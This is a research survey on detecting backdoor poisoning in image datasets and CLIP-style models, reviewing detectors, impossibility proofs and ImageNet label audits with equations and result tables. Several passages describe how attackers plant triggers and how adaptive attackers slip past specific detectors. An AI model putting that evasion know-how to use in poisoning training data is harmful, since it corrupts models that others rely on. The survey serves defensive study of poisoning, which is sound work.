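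$$s_\phi(\alpha p) \approx \frac{1}{p}\sum_{z\in\Phi}\left(\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i\in\Phi}w_{z,i} \;-\; \frac{1}{n-p}\sum_{i\notin\Phi}w_{z,i}\right).$$

The bracketed term compares the average influence on $z$ of examples with the feature and examples without it. A feature is therefore strong when training on examples that have it helps the model on other such examples much more than training on the rest of the dataset does.

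The detector searches for the trigger by looking for the group of $p$ examples that maximizes this quantity. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that this group is exactly the set of poisoned examples if the trigger's lead $\delta$ is large enough compared with the datamodels' error. The guarantee applies only to an exact solution for the correct $p$, which the defender doesn't know in practice. The problem is also NP-hard, and even a simplified version took commercial software several days.

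The researchers therefore used an approximate search that starts with a random group and keeps making the swap that improves the total most, until no swap helps. They ran it 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120 examples, and gave a high score to examples that often ended up in the final group.

They tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10, in which small pixel patterns served as triggers. In each test they removed the highest-scoring 10% of the training pictures (20% in the second test) and trained a new model. The table compares the result with the method of Jin and colleagues:

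| Attack | Poisoned share | Trigger success, no defence | After the strongest-feature detector | After Jin and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Relabelled | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 2. Relabelled | 5% | 96.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 3. Relabelled | 1.5% | 50.5% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 4. Relabelled | 5% | 99.2% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| 5. Clean-label, with added noise | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
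| 6. Clean-label, with added noise | 5% | 58.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| 7. Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 26.1% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| 8. Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 50.6% | 3.4% | 26.1% |

Jin and colleagues' method did slightly better than the new detector on the first six attacks, and it reduced accuracy by under one percentage point, compared with 1.6 to 3.3 for the new detector. It did much worse on the last two, in which the attacker only added the trigger to correctly labelled pictures. These attacks are the most like the hats, and the poor results on them fit the predicted weakness of the method's assumption.

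The second attack showed the first gap in the justification. With half the data in each subset, a typical model saw about 1,250 poisoned pictures, and adding more no longer changed the margin. The trigger's measured strength was therefore close to zero, even though the trigger worked very well. Because the researchers knew which pictures they had poisoned, they could check how often the strength estimate ranked a poisoned picture above a clean one. It did so only 60.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they reduced the subsets to 30% of the data, the figure rose to 99.3%. A defender who did not know the poisoned share would not know which subset size to choose.

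The approximate search reduced accuracy further. In the third and fourth attacks, the strength estimate ranked poisoned pictures correctly about 98% of the time, but the scores from the search did so only 74% and 80% of the time. Removing a tenth of the data still disabled both triggers.

Because of that large margin for error, at least 85% of the removed pictures must have been clean when 1.5% of the data was poisoned. The detector can therefore protect a model without identifying which pictures an attacker supplied. If tennis balls or feeders were the strongest feature, it should flag pictures containing them.

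The method would be hard to use on a large collection because it requires so much computation. Each experiment required training 100,000 models, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors even with tiny CIFAR-10 images and a network that trained in 40 seconds. The datamodels also need a weight for every pair of training examples, which comes to 2.5 billion weights for CIFAR-10 and over a trillion for ImageNet.

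### Traces left by practical attacks

An attacker who wants a reliable trigger cannot always make the poisoned data look like ordinary data. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of poisoning in CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned web pictures, and trained CLIP models on poisoned versions of it. In the simplest attack, they added a 16-by-16-pixel patch to 0.01% of the pictures and gave those pictures captions that mentioned a banana. The patch then worked as a trigger every time in a model with a ResNet50 image component.

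The detector compares each picture's representation with those of other pictures in a random batch. When poisoning is rare, the batch seldom contains other pictures with the patch, so a poisoned picture's nearest neighbours are clean and relatively far away. If $r_k(q)$ is the distance from picture $q$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour and $N_k(q)$ is the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours, the score is

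$$\text{score}(q) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o\in N_k(q)}\frac{r_k(q)}{r_k(o)}.$$

A score well above 1 means $q$ lies in an emptier region than its neighbours. In the simple attack, a poisoned picture had a higher score than a clean one 99.9% of the time.

Huang and colleagues also tested a clean-label version, in which the patch appeared only on pictures whose captions already mentioned the target. With ResNet50, the detector ranked these correctly 97% of the time, so poisoning can leave a trace even when picture and caption match. With a different image component, ViT-B-16, the best of the related distance measures reached only 71%, though the attack succeeded only 19% of the time.

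This is a good practical reply to Khaddaj and colleagues, but it doesn't refute them. It relies on the first of their four assumptions, and the triggers in these tests were artificial patterns, filters and distortions, which ordinary photographs don't contain. A later section covers tests of older detectors on co-occurring objects, which are closer to the case of the hats.

The same detector also found a case of unknown origin. The original CC3M contains 798 similar pictures of birthday cakes with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. Huang and colleagues "suspect" that this is a natural trigger. To check, they searched two trained models for a pattern that would make them match other pictures to the cake caption. The patterns they found did so for 92% and 99% of ImageNet test pictures.

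The search is weaker evidence than the researchers suggest. Tao and colleagues found at least one natural backdoor in every normally trained model they examined, so finding one for the cake caption does not show that the 798 pictures caused the weakness. Comparing it with captions that appear only once would help, but would not show whether someone had repeated the cake pictures on purpose. Ordinary duplication of stock images seems much more likely.

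### What theory allows and rules out

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) had already shown that detection is possible under stronger assumptions. In its setting, the attacker mislabels the poisoned examples, and the defender knows every change that the attacker might use as a trigger. The defender trains a model to predict each example's given label under every permitted change. The model must then still classify a clean picture of a table as a table when a pencil is added, but in the poisoned examples, tables with pencils are labelled as chairs.

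No model can satisfy both requirements, so with enough poisoned examples the training loss stays high, which reveals a problem. If the loss is low, the model resists the backdoor. In a test on handwritten digits, the loss rose with the share of poisoned examples, as predicted. But the contradiction depends on wrong labels, so correctly labelled images of cats in hats don't create one. Manoj and Blum describe such clean-label attacks as harder to detect.

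Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, extended the negative argument to a better-informed defender. Let $P_0$ be the distribution of clean examples, $P_b$ the distribution of poisoned ones and $\gamma$ the poisoned share. The detector must decide whether the training data came from $P_0$ or from the mixture

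$$P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1-\gamma)P_0.$$

The detector receives the whole training set and the exact $P_0$, which in the hat example includes how often cats wear hats in genuine uploads. It does not receive $P_b$, because it is supposed to work against any attack.

Pichler and colleagues prove that if the number of possible examples is infinite, no such detector can guarantee better results than a coin toss. For any detector, some combination of clean data and attack reduces it to guessing. If there are $M$ possible pictures, the number of training examples $N$ must be at least roughly

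$$N \gtrsim \sqrt{\beta M \log\frac{1}{2r}},$$

where $r$ is the error rate that the defender will accept, and a small $\beta$ means that clean and poisoned examples overlap very little. Even with $\beta = 0.001$, which should make the task easy, a 10% error rate would require at least $10^{3697}$ examples for pictures the size of CIFAR-10's and $10^{181252}$ for ImageNet's.

These numbers do not estimate how much data a real detector needs, because $M$ counts every possible arrangement of pixel values. Nearly all of those look like static, and real photographs are a tiny, highly structured subset. The result also covers the worst possible attack, so it does not rule out detection in particular circumstances. It suggests that in practice a detector needs some assumption about the attacker or the data, as Khaddaj and colleagues also conclude.

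In a small simulation, Pichler and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit such an assumption. Their detector summarises 150 data points by a single statistic and compares its distribution with that of clean data. The attacker, who knows the statistic, shifts and relabels half the points without changing the statistic's distribution. This moves the classifier's decision boundary without triggering the detector.

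They also point out that the published results for nearly all defences cover only backdoored models, not how often the defences flag clean ones. Similarly, all eight of Khaddaj and colleagues' tests used poisoned data, so they don't show how often the method would flag clean data.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describe a different kind of attacker, a dishonest model trainer who can hide a backdoor directly in a model's parameters.

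### Information from outside the dataset

A defender with information beyond the files and labels may be able to tell the two histories of the hats apart. In *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) respond directly to Khaddaj and colleagues with a proof that effective poisoning is detectable. Their defender compares the suspect dataset with data known to be clean.

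The test trains one model on each dataset and applies both to a new picture $x$. For each label $y$, it calculates a p-value $p_D(x,y)$, the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than $x$ fits $y$. The labels that remain plausible at a threshold $\varepsilon$ form the set

$$\Gamma_D^{\varepsilon}(x) = \{\,y : p_D(x,y) > \varepsilon\,\}.$$

The test flags the picture if the sets from the two datasets have no label in common. For two independent clean datasets, the probability of a flag should be at most $1-(1-\varepsilon)^2$, or about 10% when $\varepsilon = 0.05$. A successful trigger causes flags regularly, because the clean data supports the true class and the poisoned data supports only the attacker's.

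On CIFAR-10 with 0.1% of the pictures poisoned by a patch, the test missed 2.4% of pictures with the trigger and flagged 0.8% of clean ones. Esfandiari and colleagues also tried Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that slightly alters some training pictures to make the model misclassify one chosen, unaltered picture. The attack succeeded in 35 of 100 trials. The test missed 9% of cases and raised false alarms in 3%.

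The comparison in the patch experiments was unusually favourable because the clean reference was the same training set before it was poisoned. Esfandiari and colleagues do not know how little clean data would be enough. Their definition of an effective attack also excludes attackers who add new examples to create a misleading correlation, as in the second history of the hats.

Even if the test worked there, it would show only that the new pictures had changed the model's predictions. Suppose an earlier copy of the dataset had no cats in hats, and a model trained on the new copy labels a dog in a hat as a cat. The test could flag the picture of the dog whether the 40 new pictures came from an attacker or from cat owners.

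*SAGE* (2026) uses more direct information: a small set of examples independently verified as clean or poisoned, including clean examples from every class. The defender uses this set to clean the rest of the dataset. For the hats, this could mean tracing ten pictures to their owners and judging the other 30 by their similarity to those ten. The defender does not need to know which attack took place, but someone has to verify the examples first, and an attacker's pictures may closely resemble a genuine owner's.

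*EX-RAY* tries to distinguish natural triggers from planted ones in a finished model, using a few clean pictures of each class. It first finds the smallest set of internal measurements that separates two classes, such that swapping their values makes the model mistake each class for the other. It then does the same for pictures with and without a suspected trigger. If the two sets largely overlap, it classifies the trigger as natural. In one example of a natural trigger, a 25-by-25-pixel patch resembling a junco's eyes and beak made a clean ImageNet model misclassify 78% of hummingbird pictures.

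The method removed 78% to 100% of an existing scanner's false alarms on models from the IARPA programme and other sources, while missed backdoors rose by up to 30%. But it defines a "natural" trigger by how the model processes it, not by how it got into the data. If both histories of the hats lead to the same trained model, and the defender has the same clean pictures, *EX-RAY* must return the same result for both.

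To establish who planted a correlation, an inspector needs evidence of where the pictures came from. For instance, a record showing that one new account uploaded all 40 hat pictures on the same afternoon would make it more likely that the correlation was planted, even though the files and labels would be the same.

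## Tests of methods that search training data for poisoned images

Most detectors do not need a record of who supplied an image. They search for traces that poisoning leaves in the data, the trained model or its predictions. Researchers have tested them mainly on artificial trigger patterns, but Wenger and colleagues also tested five on natural backdoor datasets. In these datasets, photographs containing an object such as jeans are relabelled so that the object acts as a trigger.

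### How four standard defences work

Activation Clustering uses a model trained on the data being searched. It divides the model's internal representations of all the pictures with a given label into two groups. If the pictures labelled "chair" include both real chairs and relabelled tables with pencils, the two kinds should fall into different groups. The method usually treats the smaller group as suspicious.

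Spectral Signatures also examines the representations one label at a time. If $h_i$ represents picture $i$, $\bar h$ is the average for its label, and $v$ is the direction along which the representations vary most, the picture's score is

$$\tau_i = \big(v^{\top}(h_i-\bar h)\big)^2.$$

Poisoned pictures should differ from the rest of the class in a consistent way, which stretches the class along $v$ and gives them high scores. The defender removes the highest-scoring pictures and retrains the model.

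Neural Cleanse inspects the trained model. For each class, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign pictures from other classes to that class. A backdoor provides a shortcut to the attacker's class, so that class should need a much smaller patch than the others. The method identifies a suspected target class but not the poisoned training pictures.

STRIP inspects the images that people submit to a deployed model. It blends each image with clean ones. The model's predictions should vary if the image is ordinary, but should stay on the attacker's class if it contains a strong trigger.

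### Results on the natural backdoor datasets

Wenger and colleagues tested models trained on six datasets. The triggers were jeans, chain-link fence and doormat from ImageNet, and wheel, jeans and chair from Open Images. The fifth defence, SentiNet, looks for triggers in heat maps of the model's predictions.

| Defence | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Models in which it flagged the right target class | 16% |
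| Activation Clustering | Poisoned pictures identified | 9.7 ± 10.8% |
| Spectral Signatures | Poisoned pictures identified | 65.0 ± 4.3% |
| STRIP | Poisoned pictures identified | 4.0 ± 4.0% |
| SentiNet | Pictures in which the heat map touched the trigger | 56.9 ± 18.5% |

The first four figures are the same in the preprint and the NeurIPS version.

Neural Cleanse did little better than picking one of ten classes at random, which would be right 10% of the time. It searches for a small trigger, but a fence can cover most of a picture, and jeans have no fixed shape or position. That variation probably also makes STRIP less effective, because the trigger has to remain recognisable after STRIP blends the image with others.

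The large share of poisoned data may have contributed to Activation Clustering's poor result. In a ten-class dataset of the minimum size, the target class would contain 250 correctly labelled pictures and 625 poisoned ones. A method that treats the smaller group as poisoned would flag the correctly labelled pictures. An attacker who poisoned less of the data would not get this advantage.

SentiNet's figure is a best case because the researchers gave it the correct target class and pictures known to contain the trigger, then checked by eye whether the heat map touched any part of the trigger. They expected SentiNet's other steps to do worse because those steps look for small triggers.

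The survey by Abbasi and colleagues describes filters based on a model's internal representations as effective against many attacks that use wrong labels or patches. The natural backdoor datasets also have wrong labels, so these results suggest that how well the filters work depends heavily on the kind of trigger.

### Why removal can fail after detection

Spectral Signatures found nearly two-thirds of the poisoned images, but removing everything it flagged and retraining reduced trigger success by only 4% on average, partly because many poisoned images remained. A detector that finds 65% of 625 poisoned images misses about 219.

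The number of clean pictures removed also matters. Let $\pi$ be the poisoned share before removal, $r$ the share of poisoned pictures that the detector flags and $f$ the share of clean pictures that it flags. The poisoned share after removal is

$$\pi' = \frac{\pi(1-r)}{\pi(1-r)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

If 20% of the pictures are poisoned ($\pi = 0.2$) and the detector flags 65% of those ($r = 0.65$), the data left after removing the flagged pictures would still be 8% poisoned, even if no clean pictures were flagged. If the detector also flagged 65% of the clean pictures, the poisoned share would stay at 20%. Wenger and colleagues do not report how many clean pictures Spectral Signatures flagged, so the 65% alone doesn't show that it could tell poisoned pictures from clean ones.

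Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, examined the gap between detection and protection more closely. They used FLIP, an attack that changes 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels but none of the images. The trigger, a faint wave pattern, appears only in test images. FLIP made a model classify 99.7% of trucks with the trigger as deer, and 94.7% of dogs with the trigger as cats.

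They compared several ways of finding the wrong labels. One checks whether a picture's nearest neighbours have the same label. Another compares the picture with the average of each class, which they call a prototype. If $f_i$ represents the picture, $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$ and $\tilde y_i$ is the picture's label, the prototype score is

$$p(i) = \max_c\, f_i^{\top}\mu_c - f_i^{\top}\mu_{\tilde y_i}.$$

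The score is high when another class fits the picture much better than its own label does. A third method, Confident Learning, uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to find label errors. For the dog attack, each method removed 2,728 pictures before retraining. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random poisoned picture above a random clean one:

| Method | AUROC | Trigger success after retraining |
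|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 0.967 | 53.6% |
| Confident Learning | 0.959 | 67.3% |
| Class prototypes | 0.951 | 25.7% |

The prototype method had the lowest AUROC but gave the best protection. AUROC depends on the whole ranking, but the defender removes only the top-ranked images. A method can have a high AUROC because it ranks most clean images very low, yet still rank too many clean images above the poisoned ones.

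The source of the representations mattered even more than the method. Dey and Islam's nearest-neighbour check had an AUROC of 0.967 on representations from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, but 0.546, barely better than guessing, on representations from the poisoned model. A model trained on the poisoned labels learns to group pictures by those labels, including the wrong ones, so its representations are poorly suited to checking them.

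The older defences also removed far more clean data than the prototype method, which removed 69 clean pictures to catch 90% of the poisoned trucks. To catch the same share, Activation Clustering removed 8,630, Spectral Signatures removed 11,145, and SPECTRE, a more robust variant of Spectral Signatures, removed 8,555. On the dog attack, Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE never reached 90%, even after removing half of every class.

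These results are encouraging for detecting relabelled photographs. If a photograph shows a guitar beside jeans, DINOv2 should place it near other guitar photographs, whatever its label. But Dey and Islam did not test physical triggers. DINOv2 sorts CIFAR-10 pictures with 96.3% accuracy, but it may do worse on cluttered scenes or unfamiliar subjects. The method would also not detect a clean-label attack, because every label fits its picture.

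An attacker who knows about the prototype method can avoid it. Dey and Islam restricted the attacker to label changes that the method would score as unsuspicious. On the dog attack, the method then caught 1.4% of the changes, while the nearest-neighbour check caught 58.5%. Switching to that check did not measurably improve the retrained model. However, the restriction also weakened the attack. Even with no defence, it worked on fewer than a third of the pictures, compared with 94.7% for the unrestricted attack.

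### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, give the defender 30 trusted pictures of each class. For every training picture, their method finds the mixture of trusted pictures from the same class that best reproduces its representation $h_i$, then keeps the remainder:

$$r_i = h_i - \sum_j \alpha_{ij}h_j^{r}, \qquad \alpha_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j\alpha_{ij}=1.$$

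Here $h_j^r$ represents a trusted picture and $\alpha_{ij}$ is its weight in the mixture. For a cat in a hat, a mixture of trusted cats might reproduce the breed and pose but leave the hat in the remainder. The method looks for a class in which many remainders point the same way, much more strongly than in other classes. It then flags the pictures in that class that lie furthest in that direction.

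Yang and colleagues tested this method on twelve attacks, four of them clean-label, using small images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. On average, it found at least 99.7% of the poisoned images in each dataset and wrongly flagged between 0.23% and 1.96% of the clean ones. Removing the flagged images and retraining cut average trigger success to below 1%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen images from each class left it at about 60% or more.

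The attack closest to a natural trigger was BAAT, which keeps the labels correct and uses a meaningful attribute of the picture as the trigger. The table gives the share of poisoned pictures found, followed by the share of clean pictures wrongly flagged:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 100% / 2.4% | 100% / 0.1% | 100% / 0.3% |
| SAM-Beatrix | 91% / 5.0% | 98% / 5.0% | 90% / 5.0% |
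| Confusion Training | 100% / 4.9% | 98% / 1.8% | 0% / 1.7% |
| SPECTRE | 97% / 0.0% | 100% / 0.0% | 40% / 0.2% |

The researchers gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images, which a real defender would not know. Confusion Training, which deliberately mislabels some clean images during training, found nearly all the poisoned images in two datasets and none in the third, so a good result on one dataset is weak evidence that a method will work on another.

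SCR's low false-positive rates are averages over the whole dataset, but the method normally flags pictures only in the class it suspects. On CIFAR-100, a false-positive rate of 0.43% is about 215 pictures. Each class has 500 training pictures, so if all 215 come from the attacked class, the method discards roughly two-fifths of that class's clean pictures. When Yang and colleagues switched off the step that selects suspicious classes, the false-positive rate rose to between 47% and 63%.

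SCR's selection step correctly flagged no class in any of the three datasets when the data was untampered. The step assumes that the attacker has a single target class, so an attack on several classes could make each target stand out less. The main tests also used attackers who had not tailored their images to the method.

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed *TraceGuard*, a filter for pictures paired with text. They argue that an attacker can make each pair look plausible, but that enough pairs must still push the model towards the same wrong association. This argument resembles the strongest-feature assumption of Khaddaj and colleagues, but TraceGuard looks for signs of the association without training the model first.

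One of its six measurements finds the $k$ pictures most like picture $i$ and compares their texts with its own. If $e_i$ represents the text of pair $i$ and $N_i$ is the set of similar pictures, the measurement is

$$S_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\in N_i} e_i^{\top}e_j.$$

A low value means that similar pictures have different texts. Other measurements detect phrases that recur across the dataset and test whether deleting a phrase makes a text fit its picture better. TraceGuard ranks the pairs in several ways and looks for those near the top of more than one ranking.

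Li and colleagues report that, across 19 attack set-ups, the method removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned pairs and 5.4% of the clean ones. In 13 of the set-ups, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time after retraining. They also report that the method failed against some attackers who knew how it worked, and that it removed pairs from datasets with no poison.

For semantic backdoors, in which unusual but natural pictures activate a class, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, check the model and not the data. They imagine a consumer protection authority that hires a company to train a model on a known clean dataset. The authority trains fewer than 30 models of its own, some clean and some with backdoors. It then measures how far the company's model $\theta$ is from the clean models $\theta_i$:

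$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}_i\; d(\theta,\theta_i).$$

A score above a threshold suggests a backdoor. In the most reliable version, the authority asked the company to use adversarial training and compared the models on artificial inputs designed to reveal a backdoor. This often separated clean and poisoned models completely. Berta and colleagues also tested a company that tried to avoid detection. Their method helps someone who distrusts the company but not someone who distrusts the dataset, because the authority has to start with clean data.

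Test conditions in this field are generally easier than those a defender would face. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Only about 20% of the papers used the 1,000-class ImageNet. Few tests included clean-label attacks, and even fewer included attackers who knew about the defence. When Abad and colleagues repeated tests on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks, the defences performed substantially worse.

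### How many flags are right

Even a detector with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms when poisoned images are rare. Suppose a dataset of 1,000,000 images contains 1,000 poisoned ones, and a detector catches 65% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 650 poisoned images, miss 350, and flag 9,990 clean ones, so only about 6% of the flagged images would be poisoned.

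In general, the share of correct flags is

$$\Pr[\text{poisoned}\mid\text{flagged}] = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi+f(1-\pi)}.$$

The next table applies the average rates from the two 2026 studies to the same imaginary dataset. The rates might be quite different on real data of that size, so this only illustrates the effect of rarity:

| Rates | Poisoned pictures flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Correct flags |
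|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 650 | 9,990 | 6% |
| SCR on Tiny ImageNet | 998 | 2,298 | 30% |
| TraceGuard | 984 | 53,946 | 2% |

TraceGuard detects almost all poisoned images, but about 98% of the images it flags would be clean. If it wrongly flagged clean pairs at the same rate in Re-LAION-5B, it would remove nearly 300 million of them.

Huang and colleagues removed 10% of a poisoned version of CC3M and retrained CLIP from scratch, with little effect on its ordinary performance. They also found that removing 5% was enough to counter several kinds of trigger. In their simplest attack, only 0.01% of the pictures were poisoned, so a 10% cut would contain at least 999 clean pictures for every poisoned one. Losing that many clean pictures is acceptable when the goal is to protect a model and plenty of data remains, but the fact that a picture was flagged would be almost useless as evidence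 against whoever supplied it.

False alarms may also affect some kinds of images more than others. A filter that removes unusual groups of images could remove most pictures of a rare animal or an uncommon kind of clothing while overall accuracy hardly changes.

### Ranking correlations by co-occurrence

An auditor can also start with the objects in the images. Wenger and colleagues suggest that their method for finding candidate triggers could help others find spurious correlations and biases. Auditors would need some way to rank pairs of object classes, because the 483 Open Images classes used in the study form 116,403 pairs, which would take one reviewer about 1,940 hours at one minute each.

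Raw counts would put common objects at the top. An auditor can correct for this by comparing the observed count with the count expected if the objects appeared independently. If $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the numbers of pictures containing each object, $M_{ij}$ is the number containing both and $N$ is the size of the dataset, the ratio is

$$\text{lift}_{ij} = \frac{N\,M_{ij}}{n_i\,n_j}.$$

For example, if 5,000 of 100,000 pictures contain jeans and 1,000 contain guitars, about 50 would contain both by chance. If 150 contain both, the lift is 3.

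Ranking objects by centrality suits a search for those an attacker could use for relabelling. For natural triggers, ranking by the share $M_{ij}/n_i$ is more useful. This share would be close to 1 for hummingbird feeders in ImageNet.

A high rank in such a list doesn't show that a model learned the correlation, so an auditor still has to test the model on pictures that contain the object but not the class.

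A pair's high rank doesn't show that anyone planted the correlation, since some pair ranks first in every dataset. A relabelling attack doesn't move any objects, so their counts don't change if an outside program identifies them. Counting also misses patterns that have no label, such as watermarks or high contrast. Combinations such as Chen and colleagues' three-object trigger are also a problem, because the 483 classes form about 18.7 million groups of three.

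To detect poisoning that relabels images, counting labelling errors would be more useful than counting objects. An auditor could compare how often tables are mislabelled with and without a pencil in the picture. If 90% of tables with pencils are labelled "chair" but only 1% of other tables are, that difference is much more suspicious than the number of pencils. It would justify checking the pictures and finding out who labelled them, although one careless annotator who happened to receive that batch could have produced the same pattern.

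## What audits of labels and image content reveal

To compare mislabelled photographs of tables with and without a pencil, an auditor needs to know which photographs contain a pencil and which labels are wrong. ImageNet's own labels provide neither piece of information because each picture has only one label, although pictures contain an average of 2.9 objects according to the machine-made labels that Wenger and colleagues used.

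### Objects that a single label leaves out

The labels behind the 2.9 figure come from *Re-labeling ImageNet* (2021), which used a classifier trained on a large extra collection to assign classes to every region of the 1.28 million training pictures. People who relabelled ImageNet's validation pictures found fewer objects. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) collected the top predictions of 72 models for 20,000 of these pictures, and three trained reviewers judged each prediction. They found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the pictures, with an average of 2.3 for those pictures, which works out at about 1.2 labels per picture overall. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) reached almost the same average for the whole validation set, with 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures.

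Reviewers who only judge models' suggestions cannot record an object that no model suggested. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) instead had seven trained annotators draw boxes around objects, with models' suggestions as optional help. The annotators found multiple classes in 33.3% of the validation pictures. In one picture labelled "barbershop", they added a television, a vase and two clocks, among other things. The first rule covered every visible object, but the labels then depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the final rule covers only objects that people notice immediately.

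Differences in such rules probably explain much of the gap between 1.2 and 2.9. The higher figure isn't necessarily wrong, because in the 20 pictures that Wenger's group checked by hand, the machine labels missed about as many objects as they wrongly added. The stricter rules are less suited to a search for triggers, because they tend to exclude objects that people miss at a quick look, such as a pencil at the edge of a table or a pair of jeans in the background.

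An attacker would poison the training pictures, whose extra labels come from machines. Counts based on these labels can be circular, since a classifier that has learned to associate feeders with hummingbirds may report a hummingbird at every feeder. Chen, Harun and Kanan (2026), in *Unlocking ImageNet's Multi-Object Nature*, tried to avoid this problem by judging each region of a picture separately. They trained a small classifier only on regions that matched the original label, then applied it to all regions. More than 20% of the training pictures received several confident labels.

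Datasets with many labels per picture also leave some objects unlabelled. In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) relabelled the 5,000 validation pictures of COCO and raised the number of boxed objects from 36,781 to 51,487. Most of the added objects were small, partly hidden or crowded together.

### How the question shaped the label

The workers who checked ImageNet's labels saw one proposed class at a time and did not know what the other classes were. In *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) asked workers the same kind of question about 10,000 validation pictures, but with about 14 possible classes for each picture. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other class at least as often as the ImageNet label. They often accepted as many as ten classes for a picture, even when it seemed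 to show only one object.

Tsipras and colleagues then showed new workers the most popular classes side by side, and asked them to pick one label for each object and one for the main object. These workers chose far fewer labels than the earlier ones. They found several objects in 2,156 of the pictures. For 650 of those pictures, the main object most workers picked did not match the ImageNet label.

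In such pictures, the label mostly reflects the search query that found the photograph. Shankar and colleagues give the example of a picture labelled "picket fence" that shows a groom and a gown in front of the fence. Models learn these labelling patterns. Most pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so Beyer and colleagues calculated that a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match ImageNet's label 29.9% of the time. Two strong models from that period matched it 71.1% of the time, so they must have used a cue that nobody had planted, other than which objects were present.

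Pictures with several valid labels also let an attacker manipulate a dataset in ways that a check for correct labels would not detect. If a photograph shows both a desktop computer and a monitor, either label is correct. An attacker could switch the label from one to the other only when the picture also contains a coffee mug, and every label would still name an object in view. The studies of relabelling don't test whether a model would learn a reliable trigger from this.

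### How programs find wrong labels

A label that names nothing in the picture is easier to challenge. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten test sets for such errors with confident learning, one of the methods that Dey and Islam compared. It uses a model's predictions for pictures that the model did not train on. From these it estimates a table $Q$, in which $Q_{ij}$ is the share of all pictures that have the label $i$ but truly belong to class $j$. The share of wrong labels is then

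$$\rho = 1-\sum_i Q_{ii}.$$

Suppose that a dataset has only tables and chairs. If 45% of the pictures are correctly labelled tables and 49% are correctly labelled chairs, $\rho$ is 6%. To decide which 6% to flag, the method calculates a margin for each picture $x$ with label $y$,

$$p_y(x)-\max_{j\neq y}p_j(x),$$

where $p_j(x)$ is the probability that the model gives class $j$. It flags the pictures with the lowest margins, because these are the ones for which the model most prefers another class.

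The method flagged 5,440 of the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set. Five workers looked at each flagged picture and said whether they saw the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. They confirmed 2,916 as errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. In 597 of those, most workers saw both classes, so the label was incomplete but not strictly wrong. The 5.83% is a lower bound on the share the workers would have called errors, because nobody checked the pictures the method did not flag. Volkov and colleagues, who looked at every picture, put the share of incorrect labels at about 12%.

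Confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class, but in the pencil attack it depends on whether a pencil is present. A more serious problem is that a model trained on poisoned labels is bad at detecting them, as Dey and Islam found. Testing the model on pictures it did not train on doesn't help, because those also include tables with pencils labelled "chair". The model may give such a table a 90% probability of being a chair and an 8% probability of being a table. The margin is then 0.82, and the wrong label appears correct. A model trained on clean data might reverse the two probabilities, giving a margin of −0.82, and the label would be flagged.

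Agreement among many models is a strong clue. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the predictions of 66 classifiers with the labels that Volkov's group had corrected. If $f$ is the share of pictures that a test flags, $\theta$ the share of flagged pictures with a wrong label and $\pi$ the share of wrong labels overall, the test finds a share

$$c=\frac{\theta f}{\pi}$$

of all the wrong labels. The last column of the table follows from this formula:

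| Pictures flagged | Share of all pictures | Flagged pictures with a wrong label | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% | 100% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | about 25% | 28% | about 63% |
| Those that all 66 classifiers get wrong | 3.8% | 61% | about 21% |

Most of the labels flagged by the strictest test are wrong, but the test misses about four in five wrong labels. The reference labels used to judge such tests are also uncertain. Guo found that the relabellings by Beyer's and Volkov's groups agree for only 86% of the pictures on whether ImageNet's label is right.

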